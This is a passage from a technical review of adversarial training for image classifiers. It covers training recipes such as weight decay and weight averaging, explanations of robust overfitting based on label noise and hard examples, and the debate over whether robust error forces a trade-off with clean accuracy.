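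However, the retuned version improved on TRADES as published by 1.2 points, not 3.8. The WRN-34-10 that Zhang and colleagues released scored 53.08% at ε = 0.031, and the retuned version averaged 54.28% over five runs at the same limit. When Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES with its original weight decay, they got only 51.85%, so their version of the old method was weaker than the original.

The training schedule probably explains this. The paper describes weight decay as the only difference from the original, but on the study's code page, *Bag of Tricks for AT*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) add that they also trained for 110 epochs, while the original stopped after 76. With a small weight decay, the extra epochs left more time to overfit. The 1.2-point gain is therefore the better estimate of what retuning added, and it is still larger than most gaps between methods on the list.

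The retuned networks also settle the original puzzle. With equal weight decay and eval mode for both methods, TRADES beat PGD-AT in robust accuracy by 53.80% to 51.93% on the WRN-34-10 and by 54.39% to 53.14% on the WRN-34-20, but its clean accuracy was 1.9 and 1.2 points lower. Gowal and colleagues found a similar tradeoff, with TRADES gaining 1.1 points of robust accuracy and losing 2.1 points of clean accuracy. They got nearly the same robust accuracy from PGD-AT by raising its attack limit from 8/255 to 9.6/255 during training only. PGD-AT then reached 51.81%, compared with 51.91% for TRADES, and its clean accuracy was 0.9 points higher than that of TRADES.

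The larger weight decay also helped two faster forms of adversarial training, though less. Increasing it from 0.0002 to 0.0005 raised AutoAttack accuracy from 42.99% to 44.06% for FastAT and from 44.24% to 45.66% for FreeAT. The gains may be smaller because Pang and colleagues trained these networks for only 15 and 24 epochs, which left less time for overfitting.

### The recipe

For CIFAR-10 without additional data, Pang and colleagues recommend the following settings:

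- SGD with momentum and batches of 128 images
- a weight decay of 0.0005
- 110 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.1 that drops tenfold at epochs 100 and 105
- eval mode for batch normalization while making adversarial examples
- an architecture with residual connections, which let a layer's input skip past it
- optionally, label smoothing of 0.1 to 0.2 and a smooth activation function

The Bag of Tricks code page lists only early stopping and weight decay as critical. Combining the smaller improvements gave little extra benefit. On WRN-34-10, the best combination of label smoothing and Softplus reached 53.01% accuracy under AutoAttack, 0.8 percentage points above the default and almost the same as label smoothing alone.

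The Bag of Tricks researchers tested only CIFAR-10, so they warn that their conclusions may not hold for other datasets or other forms of adversarial training. They advise other researchers to tune the basic settings on a validation set or adopt a setup that others have tested for a long time. They also encourage retraining older defenses with better settings, because some may have looked weak only because they were poorly tuned.

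### The parallel study at DeepMind

Gowal and colleagues trained more than 150 networks for a study they posted in the same month, October 2020. Their procedure was more careful because they trained two networks for each setting, used held-out images to pick the better one and the best epoch, and only then measured accuracy on the test set.

Their most useful addition was weight averaging. During training, the developer keeps a second copy of the weights, θ′, and updates it after every step:

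$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta.$$

With τ close to 1, the copy is a running average over many recent steps, and the developer uses it for testing. At τ = 0.999, robust accuracy rose from 50.80% to 52.21%, a larger gain than TRADES gave. The averaged network also stayed near its best accuracy for about 25 epochs, so the exact stopping point mattered less.

The learning rate schedule, which Pang and colleagues had mostly left alone, also mattered. The usual schedule with two sudden drops gave 50.80%, while a smooth decline along a cosine curve gave 47.49%. Rice and colleagues had also found that every smoother schedule they tried had a lower peak.

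Gowal and colleagues then combined the best choices. The table gives the gain from each, measured separately on the WRN-28-10 baseline.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| WRN-34-20, with five times as many weights | 2.11 |
| Weight averaging | 1.41 |
| TRADES instead of PGD-AT | 1.11 |
| Batches of 512 instead of 128 | 0.88 |
| SiLU instead of ReLU | 0.60 |

Adding all five gains to the baseline gives 56.9%, close to the 56.8% that the combined WRN-34-20 scored under the same attacks. The match is partly luck, since each gain is uncertain by a few tenths of a point, but the gains still show roughly where the progress came from. TRADES, the only new training loss on the list, accounts for less than a fifth of the total gain. The rest came from a larger network and settings that were mostly common in ordinary training.

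Under AutoAttack, this network scored 56.86%, about 2.5 points more than the retuned TRADES network of the same size from *Bag of Tricks*. A WRN-70-16 reached 57.20%, a record for training without additional data, but the extra size added only 0.3 points.

Additional data made a bigger difference than all these changes together. Gowal and colleagues added 500,000 photographs from a large web collection, labeled by an ordinary classifier. The baseline's robust accuracy rose from 50.80% to 58.41%, and the best combined network reached 65.88%. The images had to resemble CIFAR-10. When the researchers selected the set themselves, robust accuracy was 57.29% with 200,000 images and 59.12% with 500,000, but 58.89% with a million, probably because the later images fit the ten classes less well. The extra data also changed the best settings to longer training and larger batches, and generated images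 change them again.

### Later tests of the settings

Other researchers have reproduced the recipe's basic result. In *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) used the recipe to train a ResNet-18 variant with PGD-AT and got 48.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the original 48.51%. They tested the final weights rather than those from the best epoch, which suggests that the choice of epoch had not inflated the original score by much.

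They mainly studied training with a single attack step, which takes much less computation but can suddenly collapse to zero robust accuracy. Smooth activation functions largely or completely prevented the collapse. These functions may therefore help more with weak training attacks than in the ten-step training that Pang and colleagues studied.

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, looked at weight decay more closely. For a WRN-28-10, the best fixed value in their search was 0.00089. Smaller values led to robust overfitting, and larger ones kept the network from fitting the training images. They then let the weight decay change at every step in proportion to the gradient:

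$$\lambda_t = c\,\frac{\|\nabla L(\theta_t)\|}{\|\theta_t\|}.$$

The constant c balances the two parts of the update. When large gradients make large changes to the weights to fit the training images, the penalty grows too. This raised AutoAttack accuracy from 45.19% to 50.03% and clean accuracy from 84.31% to 87.08%.

The large gain was measured against a weak baseline. Gowal and colleagues had reached 50.80% with the same architecture and a fixed weight decay, slightly more than the adaptive version. Ghiasi and colleagues used the cosine schedule, which had scored about three points lower in the DeepMind tests, as well as a weaker training attack and 10% fewer training images. The adaptive rule may mostly make up for a poor schedule, and showing otherwise would require testing it with the better schedule.

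Larger training runs can be hard to reproduce. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes an attempt to repeat a later result by Gowal and another team, who trained a WRN-70-16 with a million synthetic images. The original model scored 63.58% under AutoAttack, but the copy reached only 59.92%, although its developers tried to match the setup, including the treatment of batch normalization. They suspect that such results depend on small details of training.

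Some researchers now adopt the recipe to make their comparisons fair, as in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (2024). But *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) still lists inconsistent training settings among the reasons why published gains are hard to attribute to a method. Its developers retrained more than twenty fast methods with the same architectures, schedules and optimizers, and without additional or synthetic data.

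## Memorization of random labels and robust overfitting

Several settings in *Bag of Tricks*, especially weight decay, matter partly because they change how soon a network starts to overfit. The group next studied why adversarial training overfits. Ordinary networks seldom have this problem. Their accuracy on test images usually keeps improving even when they can fit every training image.

### How far accuracy falls

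Rice and colleagues documented the effect in 2020. They trained a Wide ResNet with PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 and lowered the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on test images rose sharply to 56.8% under PGD-10 shortly after the first reduction, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. The table gives their accuracies under PGD in percent, with final figures averaged over the last five epochs.

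| Dataset | Attacker's limit | Best | Final | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6 | 68.9 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 43.2 | 37.5 | 5.7 |
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 6.6 |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 74.8 | 73.6 | 1.2 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 22.8 |

TRADES overfits too. Its accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4% when training ran to the end. Smoother learning rate schedules produced smoother curves but the same decline, and the gap between the best and final accuracy remained at every network width tested.

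The usual remedies for overfitting did worse than early stopping. On a ResNet-18, early stopping with held-out images gave 53.1% robust accuracy. Among networks trained to the end on CIFAR-10 alone, the best used cutout, which blanks out part of each training image, and reached 51.2%. Mixup reached 50.9%, and tuned weight decay only 44.8%.

### Training on random labels

In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong and colleagues looked for the cause in memorization. Researchers use this word loosely, but a definition by Vitaly Feldman, which Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, include in their survey, makes it precise. For a training procedure A, a training set D and an image x_i with label y_i,

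$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr_{f \leftarrow A(D)}\big[f(x_i) = y_i\big] - \Pr_{f \leftarrow A(D \setminus i)}\big[f(x_i) = y_i\big].$$

The second term is the chance that a network classifies the image correctly without having trained on it. A typical picture of a cat scores near 0, because the network can learn to recognize it from the other cats. If the labels are drawn at random from ten classes, the other images don't help the network predict this image's label, so the second term is about 0.1. An image whose random label the network fits in training therefore scores about 0.9.

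Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that ordinary networks can fit a training set with completely random labels. Adversarial training makes this harder because the network must also give the random label to every permitted perturbed version of each image. Dong and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and ten attack steps. With true labels, PGD-AT and TRADES both reached nearly 100% accuracy on attacked training images. With random labels, PGD-AT failed to converge, but TRADES still came close to 100%.

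TRADES without any regularization assigned 99.55% of attacked training images their random labels. On test images, its accuracy was 9.79% without an attack, no better than guessing, and 0.15% with one. The network therefore has enough capacity to memorize the training set robustly, so PGD-AT's failure must have another cause. Dong and colleagues saw the same contrast between TRADES and PGD-AT on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with two other architectures, and with an ℓ2 limit on the attack.

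They also conclude that regularization hardly affects the ability to memorize, but their figures only partly support this. With data augmentation and weight decay together, accuracy on attacked training images with random labels fell to 69.62%, compared with 97.28% for true labels.

### Why PGD-AT fails to converge

Dong and colleagues first tried to fix PGD-AT by changing its settings. It still failed to converge with larger networks, a weaker training attack, other optimizers or other learning rates. Only a smaller attack limit helped, with PGD-AT converging at ε = 1/255 but not at 2/255 or above. They then examined the loss J(θ), the inner maximum in PGD-AT, which is the loss on the worst permitted image.

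Their theorem assumes that the gradient of the ordinary loss L with respect to the weights changes at a limited rate K as the image changes. For any two settings of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂, it follows that

$$\|\nabla J(\theta_1) - \nabla J(\theta_2)\| \;\le\; \|\nabla L(\theta_1) - \nabla L(\theta_2)\| + 2\varepsilon K,$$

where the gradients of L are those on the clean image. The proof is short. The gradient of J is the gradient of L at the worst image, which lies within ε of the clean one, so the two gradients differ by at most εK. This happens once at θ₁ and once at θ₂, hence the factor of 2.

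When the two settings are almost identical, the first term on the right is close to zero, but 2εK stays the same size. The bound therefore allows the gradient to jump after a tiny update. This can happen when the update changes which altered image has the highest loss. If the gradient keeps jumping, successive updates partly cancel and training makes little progress.

An upper bound only shows that jumps are possible, however, and it does not separate the two methods. Dong and colleagues derive a similar bound for TRADES, with an extra term of 2βεK′, and acknowledge that K and K′ are not comparable. Their case depends on measurements:

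- In the early epochs of TRADES, the gradient of the clean loss is much larger than that of the penalty. TRADES first memorizes the clean images and only later their attacked versions, and for about 25 epochs only its clean accuracy rises.
- They split the loss of PGD-AT into the clean loss and the extra loss caused by the attack. Over the first 1,000 updates, the extra part had a consistently larger relative gradient than the penalty in TRADES.
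- They moved the initial weights a short distance in a random direction and computed new adversarial examples. The gradient of PGD-AT changed abruptly, while those of TRADES and the clean loss changed smoothly.
- From one epoch to the next, gradients on the same images pointed in less similar directions under PGD-AT.

The most convincing evidence is an intervention. They trained on a mixture of the two losses,

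$$(1-\gamma)\, L\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \gamma \max_{x' \in S(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'), y\big),$$

and raised γ gradually from 0 to 1. Training on random labels then converged. Since the loss at the end is exactly that of PGD-AT, the network can satisfy this loss once it gets there. The difficulty is in the early stage, when the clean loss gives it a steadier direction.

PGD-AT also fails to converge in settings less artificial than fully random labels. It fails when 80% of the labels are random, and when all labels are true but the perturbation limit is very large (64/255). In the second setting, TRADES reaches about 50% training accuracy.

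### Measures that miss the difference

Random labels can also be used to test theories of generalization. Many of these theories define a measure of a network's complexity and predict that simpler networks will have a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. A network that has memorized random labels has a very large gap, so its complexity should be very high under a good measure.

Dong and colleagues tested four measures of complexity on adversarially trained networks. Two use the size of the weights, divided by the margin between the logits: the product of the layers' spectral norms, which limits how much the network can amplify a change in its input, and the sum of the layers' ℓ1 norms. The third is the curvature of the loss as the image changes. All three failed, and some networks trained on random labels even scored as simpler than networks trained on true ones. The fourth, the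 flatness of the loss as the weights move in a random direction, was more reliable.

### One-hot labels as noise

Dong and colleagues attribute robust overfitting with true labels to the use of one-hot labels, which assign 100% to a single class. Some images lie close to a decision boundary, and they argue that the worst permitted version of such an image should get a less confident prediction. Suppose the right prediction for an attacked picture is 60% dog and 40% cat, but the one-hot label is dog. The loss is 0.51 at the right prediction and falls toward zero as the network grows more certain of dog. Late in training, the network memorizes these unsuitable labels, and test robustness declines.

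They offer two pieces of evidence. The first is that overfitting does not occur when ε is so small that an attack can do little to make an image ambiguous. This fits their explanation, but it fits most other explanations equally well, because a larger ε makes every part of the task harder and requires more data and a more complicated decision boundary.

The same images also tend to be hard for different networks. Dong and colleagues trained two networks with different random seeds and ranked all the training images by their loss under attack. Kendall's rank correlation between the rankings was 0.85, so the networks put about 92% of all pairs of images in the same order. For a WRN-28-10 and a ResNet-18, the correlation was 0.78. Difficulty is therefore mostly a property of the images. But the correlation would be just as high if the hard images were unusual but suitably labeled, so it does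 not show that the labels are at fault.

The word "noise" could also mislead, because Dong and colleagues do not argue that the labels in the dataset are wrong, and researchers chose limits like 8/255 so that an attack would not change the true label. In an appendix, though, Dong and colleagues show high-loss training images that are hard to recognize and may be mislabeled, so labeling errors could explain part of the effect. In *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), fitting wrong labels raised the error under attack much faster than the error on clean images.

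Chengyu Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, independently reached a similar explanation and tested it more directly. They attacked 5,000 training images once, using a network that was already robust, and then trained an ordinary network on those fixed images. The network clearly overfitted when the attack was limited to 16/255, but not when they used random Gaussian noise instead, even at 80/255, so the cause must be specific to adversarial changes. They interpret it as a shift in the true class probabilities that the label copied from the original image doesn't reflect. However, they estimate those probabilities with a trained network, so the experiment can't show whether a person would also find the images ambiguous.

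They also trained models far longer than usual, and a WRN-28-5's robust error on test images started to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. Ordinary training shows the same pattern when many labels are wrong, which supports the comparison with label noise.

### Temporal ensembling

The remedy that Dong and colleagues propose is temporal ensembling (TE), a method from 2017 for learning with few or unreliable labels. For each training image, the developer stores a running average of the network's predictions and updates it every epoch:

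$$p_i \leftarrow \eta\, p_i + (1-\eta)\, f_\theta(x_i).$$

With η = 0.9, predictions from ten or more epochs ago still make up about 35% of the average. The training loss then penalizes departures from it:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{x_i' \in S(x_i)} \Big\{ L\big(f_\theta(x_i'), y_i\big) + w\,\big\|f_\theta(x_i') - \hat p_i\big\|^2 \Big\}.$$

Here p̂_i is the average rescaled to sum to 1, and the weight w rises gradually to 30. Easy images have confident averages, so the penalty hardly affects them. For the ambiguous dog picture, suppose the average is 60% dog and 40% cat. Moving the prediction from there to 100% dog would lower the cross-entropy loss by 0.51 but add a penalty of 30 × (0.4² + 0.4²) = 9.6. If the average stays fixed, the total loss is lowest at about 61% dog, so training does little to make the network memorize the label.

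On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, TE raised PGD-AT's accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.74% to 50.59% at the best epoch and from 41.84% to 49.62% at the end of training. The table compares TE with other remedies that Dong and colleagues added to PGD-AT. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Clean, best epoch | PGD-10, final | AutoAttack, best epoch | AutoAttack, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 83.75 | 44.92 | 47.74 | 41.84 |
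| Label smoothing | 82.68 | 48.90 | 49.02 | 44.39 |
| Co-teaching | 81.94 | 50.52 | 49.60 | 48.49 |
| Self-adaptive training | 82.81 | 53.31 | 50.21 | 49.73 |
| Distillation with weight averaging | 84.84 | 53.80 | 50.42 | 49.83 |
| Temporal ensembling | 82.35 | 54.83 | 50.59 | 49.62 |

Label smoothing softens every label by the same amount, which leaves most of the overfitting in place. Self-adaptive training replaces the labels with a running average of the network's own predictions, much as TE does. Co-teaching trains two networks, each of which selects images for the other, leaving out those with suspicious labels. The distillation method comes from *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). It trains a student network partly on the predictions of an already trained teacher network and averages the student's weights over training.

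Dong and colleagues conclude that TE is more robust than the other methods. This holds under PGD-10, where TE leads by a full point at the end of training. Under AutoAttack, it leads by only 0.17 points at the best epoch and ends slightly behind both self-adaptive training and distillation. These AutoAttack gaps are too small to matter much, since TE's final accuracy varied by 0.24 points over three runs. Distillation's clean accuracy was also 2.5 points higher than TE's at the best epoch, so it performs better overall, although it requires training a teacher first.

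They chose the best epoch by PGD-10 accuracy on the test images, which slightly inflates every figure in the best-epoch columns. The final-epoch figures do not have this bias, so they are the better basis for comparison.

TE helped TRADES much less. Averaged over three runs, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.86% to 49.40% at the best epoch and from 46.73% to 48.77% at the end of training. One possible reason is that the stored averages come from clean images, so the penalty pulls the prediction on the attacked image toward earlier predictions on the clean one, which resembles what TRADES already does. If so, some of the gain for PGD-AT is unrelated to noisy labels. TE also left more overfitting in a larger network, WRN-34-10, where accuracy under PGD-10 still fell from 59.30% to 56.63%.

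Chengyu Dong, Liu and Shang got the smallest drop by mixing the one-hot label with the softened predictions of a robust teacher. They used held-out images to set the amount of softening and the proportions, and the teacher's predictions received 80% of the weight. Under AutoAttack, their ResNet-18's accuracy was 49.05% at its best and 48.80% at the end of training, compared with 47.35% and 41.42% for PGD-AT.

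### Too little data, sharp minima or hard images

Softer labels help, but this does not establish that noisy labels cause robust overfitting, since other explanations also imply that less confident training would help. The group's 2022 paper adds one such explanation, that the usual loss makes predictions change too little around each image.

The oldest alternative explanation is a shortage of data, based on the 2018 result by Schmidt and colleagues that robust learning can need many more samples than standard learning. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) develops this idea, attributing overfitting in a related training method to statistical error, the mismatch between a finite training set and the population behind it. Experiments also support the explanation. When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labeled by an ordinary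 classifier, the best accuracy of a ResNet-18 rose from about 53% to 59.8%, and severe overfitting disappeared, as it later did with generated images. None of the softer labels in the table above raised the peak nearly as much. However, a shortage of data mainly explains why test accuracy is so far below training accuracy, and does not by itself explain why further training on the same images makes the network worse.

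A second explanation is that training can end in a sharp minimum, where a small change in the weights raises the loss steeply, whereas flat minima tend to generalize better. The complexity tests by Dong and colleagues support this explanation, since flatness was the only measure that held up. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) cites earlier findings that robust networks have less curvature in weight space, and that methods for finding flat minima improve robustness as a side effect. It also points out that a badly overconfident network can have a flat loss. If a network can separate all its training images, its weights can keep growing, which makes it more and more confident while the curvature falls toward zero. Sharpness also doesn't explain why training reaches a particular minimum.

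Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, attribute robust overfitting to hard training images. They ranked the training images by average loss over training and trained a ResNet-18 on different subsets of 10,000. Test accuracy did not decline with the easiest images, but it did with random ones. With the hardest images, training failed and overfitted even more. When they trained on the full set, the loss on easy images fell first. Late in training, the loss on the hardest groups fell fastest, as robust error on test images rose.

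This account is close to that of Dong and colleagues. Both concern the same images but differ on whether the label or the image is the problem. They could both be right, since Liu and colleagues note that some of the hardest images are ambiguous or mislabeled. It is not clear that removing these images would solve the problem. Adding harder images to the easy subset improved accuracy as long as Liu and colleagues stopped training early. Co-teaching, which discards suspicious images, beat plain label smoothing but did worse than self-adaptive training, distillation and TE, which keep every image and adjust each label individually.

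### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have not settled on one explanation. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists several, including the need for data, the limits of what networks can express, and training dynamics. In theory, the problem can arise even without noise, as the title of *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021) states.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, support the view that hard training images contribute to robust overfitting. They compared the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest training images of CIFAR-10. In adversarial training, after the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, accuracy on the easy images stayed the same, while accuracy on the hard ones rose and robust accuracy on test images fell rapidly. In ordinary training, test accuracy declined only slightly. Removing the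 hard images after 100 epochs of training on the full set improved test accuracy in both kinds of training, but more in adversarial training. If the problem were purely a shortage of data, removing images should have lowered accuracy. Since the right number of images to remove is hard to find, they recommend keeping them all and smoothing each label in proportion to the image's difficulty.

In the experiments by Dong and colleagues, clean accuracy rose from 83.75% to 84.82% while robust accuracy dropped. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), covers work that may explain why clean accuracy does not fall too. According to that work, memorizing some unusual images improves clean accuracy but hardly helps robustness, while memorizing others harms performance on typical images.

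Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, studied what makes images hard to classify. They trained 60 ResNet-18 networks, using six methods and ten random seeds, and evaluated each at its peak robust accuracy. All 60 misclassified the same 5,217 training images, about a tenth of the set. The number was 8,979 for a small MobileNet-V2 and only 1,559 for a WRN-34-10. The labels were the same for every architecture, so wrong labels cannot explain most of these failures. Lee and Chung attribute them to limited capacity, arguing that the smaller networks cannot represent the features needed to identify these images robustly.

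In their theoretical analysis, a two-layer network cannot detect the useful feature in some training images. If the target for such an image is confident, the network can only match it by memorizing random details, which eventually outweigh what it has learned from the other images. If the target is uncertain, there is little to memorize, which explains why soft labels help. The theory also predicts that a teacher will do harm if it is confident about images that its student cannot learn. Consistent with this, a teacher from the best epoch reduced the student's overfitting in their experiments, while one from the last epoch, which had already overfitted, made it worse.

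But capacity is unlikely to be the whole cause. With PGD-AT alone, all ten networks missed 8,360 training images for the ResNet-18 and 2,608 for the WRN-34-10, or 69% fewer. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, the drop in PGD-10 accuracy was only 18% smaller for a WRN-34-10 (6.3 points) than for a ResNet-18 (7.7 points). If the missed images were the main cause of overfitting, the larger network should have overfitted much less.

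Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, also attribute robust overfitting to one-hot labels, but for a reason that applies to easy images too. Some features are shared between classes, as wheels are between cars and trucks. In a ten-class dataset, wheels help rule out the other eight classes, but they also raise the logit of the wrong vehicle, which a one-hot label penalizes. Once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further only by relying less on wheels and more on features of a single class. It then has less evidence for classifying an image when an attack disturbs those single-class features.

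To measure this, they computed how much each feature contributes to a class's logit on attacked images and compared these contributions between classes. Summed over all pairs of classes, the similarity was 16.7 at epoch 10, rose to 25.6 at the best epoch and fell to 9.0 at the end. With distillation, it hardly fell. The similarity rose and fell closely with robust accuracy, but this does not establish which causes which. Wei, Guo and Wang prove that, in a simplified setting with three classes, the model stops using shared features once ε exceeds a threshold, and that label smoothing raises the threshold.

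They also trained with limits above 8/255, where the noisy-label explanation predicts more overfitting because stronger attacks should make more labels unsuitable. The drop in robust accuracy shrank instead, from 5.3 points at 8/255 to 4.6 at 12/255 and 3.2 at 16/255. They argue that these networks learn fewer shared features and so have fewer to lose. But the networks' best accuracy also fell, from 47.8% to 38.7% and 31.3%. Each network lost between 10% and 12% of its best accuracy, so the result is weak evidence against the noisy-label explanation.

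## Whether the robustness-accuracy trade-off comes from the definition of robust error

Adversarial training makes networks more robust but lowers their accuracy on clean images. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) reported clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 93.81% with ordinary training and 83.51% with PGD-AT. Some researchers think this loss of accuracy is inherent in the task, while others attribute it to the training methods or a shortage of data. In its 2022 paper, the Tsinghua group attributes it to the definition of robust error, the quantity that adversarial training minimizes.

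### The case for an inherent trade-off

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a dataset on which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has d + 1 features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases}, \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1).$$

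With p = 0.95, the first feature matches the label 95% of the time. Each of the others is almost useless alone, but their average predicts the label well. For example, with d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average is centered on 0.03y with a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can change each of these features by 0.06, which is small compared with their standard deviation of 1, can move the center to −0.03y, making the sign wrong more than 99% of the time.

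Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta,$$

which is 19δ for p = 0.95. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy. After the attack, most inputs of class +1 have a first feature of +1 and an average near −0.03. A few clean inputs of class −1 look exactly the same, namely the 5% whose first feature is misleading. The classifier has to give both groups the same answer, so it can get the attacked inputs right only by getting those clean inputs wrong. The attacked inputs are 19 times as common, which gives the factor of 19.

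More data would not help, because the limit comes from the data distribution. The same is true of the artificial example behind TRADES, in which the label flips after every interval of length ε. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (2020) derives a trade-off for linear models that holds for any algorithm, regardless of computing power or amount of data.

Tsipras and colleagues also trained networks on image sets of different sizes. With few images, adversarial training could improve clean accuracy, especially on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With more images the benefit shrank, and eventually the robust networks became less accurate than the ordinary ones. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks get part of their accuracy from many weak features that an attacker can easily reverse.

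### The case against

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, object that the attacker in this example changes the true label. They require that an adversarial example still be most likely to belong to its original class under the data distribution. They use a version with two features, but the objection also applies to the numbers above. For a typical attacked input of class +1, the first feature favors +1 by 19 to 1, while the other 10,000 together favor −1 by about 66 million to 1, so −1 is the best answer even though it counts as an error.

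Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion depends on this definition. Tsipras and colleagues consider changes that a person would ignore, so they would still give the attacked input its original label. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about whether people or the statistics of the data determine the true label of an altered input.

Stutz and colleagues assumed that natural images lie near a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible images. They found that ordinary adversarial examples leave this surface almost at right angles. An attack can also search along the surface, but the examples it finds there are much like the network's ordinary mistakes and become rarer as test accuracy improves. *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* (2022) split adversarial risk into the risk from leaving the surface and the risk from moving along it, and suggested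 that there might be room to improve robustness without losing accuracy.

Stutz and colleagues also found that giving an ordinary network more training data improved its accuracy without making it less robust. This is weak evidence against a trade-off, because ordinary networks have little robustness to lose. In one version of the experiment, the attack succeeded on nearly every image regardless of the test error. Their result on a synthetic set of letters in different fonts is more relevant, where adversarial training matched the clean accuracy of ordinary training when given 1.5 to 2 times as many images.

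Yang and colleagues, one of whom was first author on TRADES, instead measured how far apart the classes are. In CIFAR-10, the smallest ℓ∞ distance between two training images of different classes is 0.212, almost seven times the usual attack limit of 0.031. They prove that if classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust to every change of up to r. This classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. A changed image is at most r from its own class and at least r from every other, so its label stays the same.

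The proof depends on the distance between whole classes, including images nobody has collected, but Yang and colleagues could measure only the dataset. Photographs also meet the separation condition easily, since two images are 0.212 apart if just one of their 3,072 color values differs by 54 steps out of 255. The network that Dong and colleagues trained on random labels was robust on its training images but useless on new ones. A robust classifier can therefore exist for a given set of images even if training cannot find one that works on new images.

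Yang and colleagues blame the remaining gap on current training methods, especially their poor generalization. Under PGD-10, their PGD-AT network was 43.51% accurate on test images, about 50 points lower than on training images. They tried dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. For TRADES with β = 6, dropout raised accuracy under PGD-10 from 48.58% to 52.32% and barely changed clean accuracy. For PGD-AT, it raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points and slightly lowered robust accuracy. Both networks were still more than eight points less accurate on clean images than a network trained in the ordinary way.

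### The self-consistent robust error

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, argue that the loss itself creates a conflict. Let p(x) be the true probabilities of the labels for image x, and q(x) the network's predicted probabilities. Ordinary training minimizes the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, and the best possible network predicts the true probabilities exactly. The usual robust error, which follows Mądry and colleagues, is

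$$R_{\text{usual}} = \mathbb{E}_x \Big[\max_{x' \in B(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,q(x')\big)\Big],$$

where B(x) is the set of images the attacker may substitute for x. This compares the prediction at the altered image x′ with the true probabilities at the original image x. The network is rewarded for giving the same prediction throughout B(x), even where the true probabilities change. As a result, the true probabilities are generally not the best solution. Pang and colleagues call this a paradox, since supervised learning treats them as the target.

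Their proposed replacement, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), compares both at x′:

$$R_{\text{SCORE}} = \mathbb{E}_x \Big[\max_{x' \in B(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x')\,\|\,q(x')\big)\Big].$$

The true probabilities now have zero error. The attacker still looks for the worst point in B(x), but the network should change its prediction wherever the true probabilities change.

Suppose, for example, that the only inputs are the points −1, 0 and 1, all equally likely, and that the true probabilities of class 1 are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The attacker may move an input by up to 1. If a network predicts the true probabilities, the attacker's best move from −1 is to 0, where the network predicts 0.5 while the target is still 0.1. The divergence is 0.368 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). It is 0.511 for a move from 0 to either side, and 0.368 for the best move from 1. A second network always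 predicts 0.5, so its usual robust error is 0.368 at the two outer points and zero in the middle.

| Network's predictions | Usual robust error | SCORE |
|---|---|---|
| True probabilities (0.1, 0.5, 0.9) | 0.416 | 0 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.245 | 0.368 |

The constant prediction has the lower usual error, even though it is useless for telling the points apart. SCORE gives the opposite ranking. No other set of predictions in this example has a lower usual error than the constant one.

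In practice, adversarial training uses a single label for each image instead of the true probabilities, so the attacker can choose a different x′ for each possible label. Pang and colleagues argue that single labels and true probabilities lead to the same weight updates. In the example, single labels make the conflict worse. The average cross-entropy loss is 1.34 for the true probabilities and 0.69 for the constant prediction.

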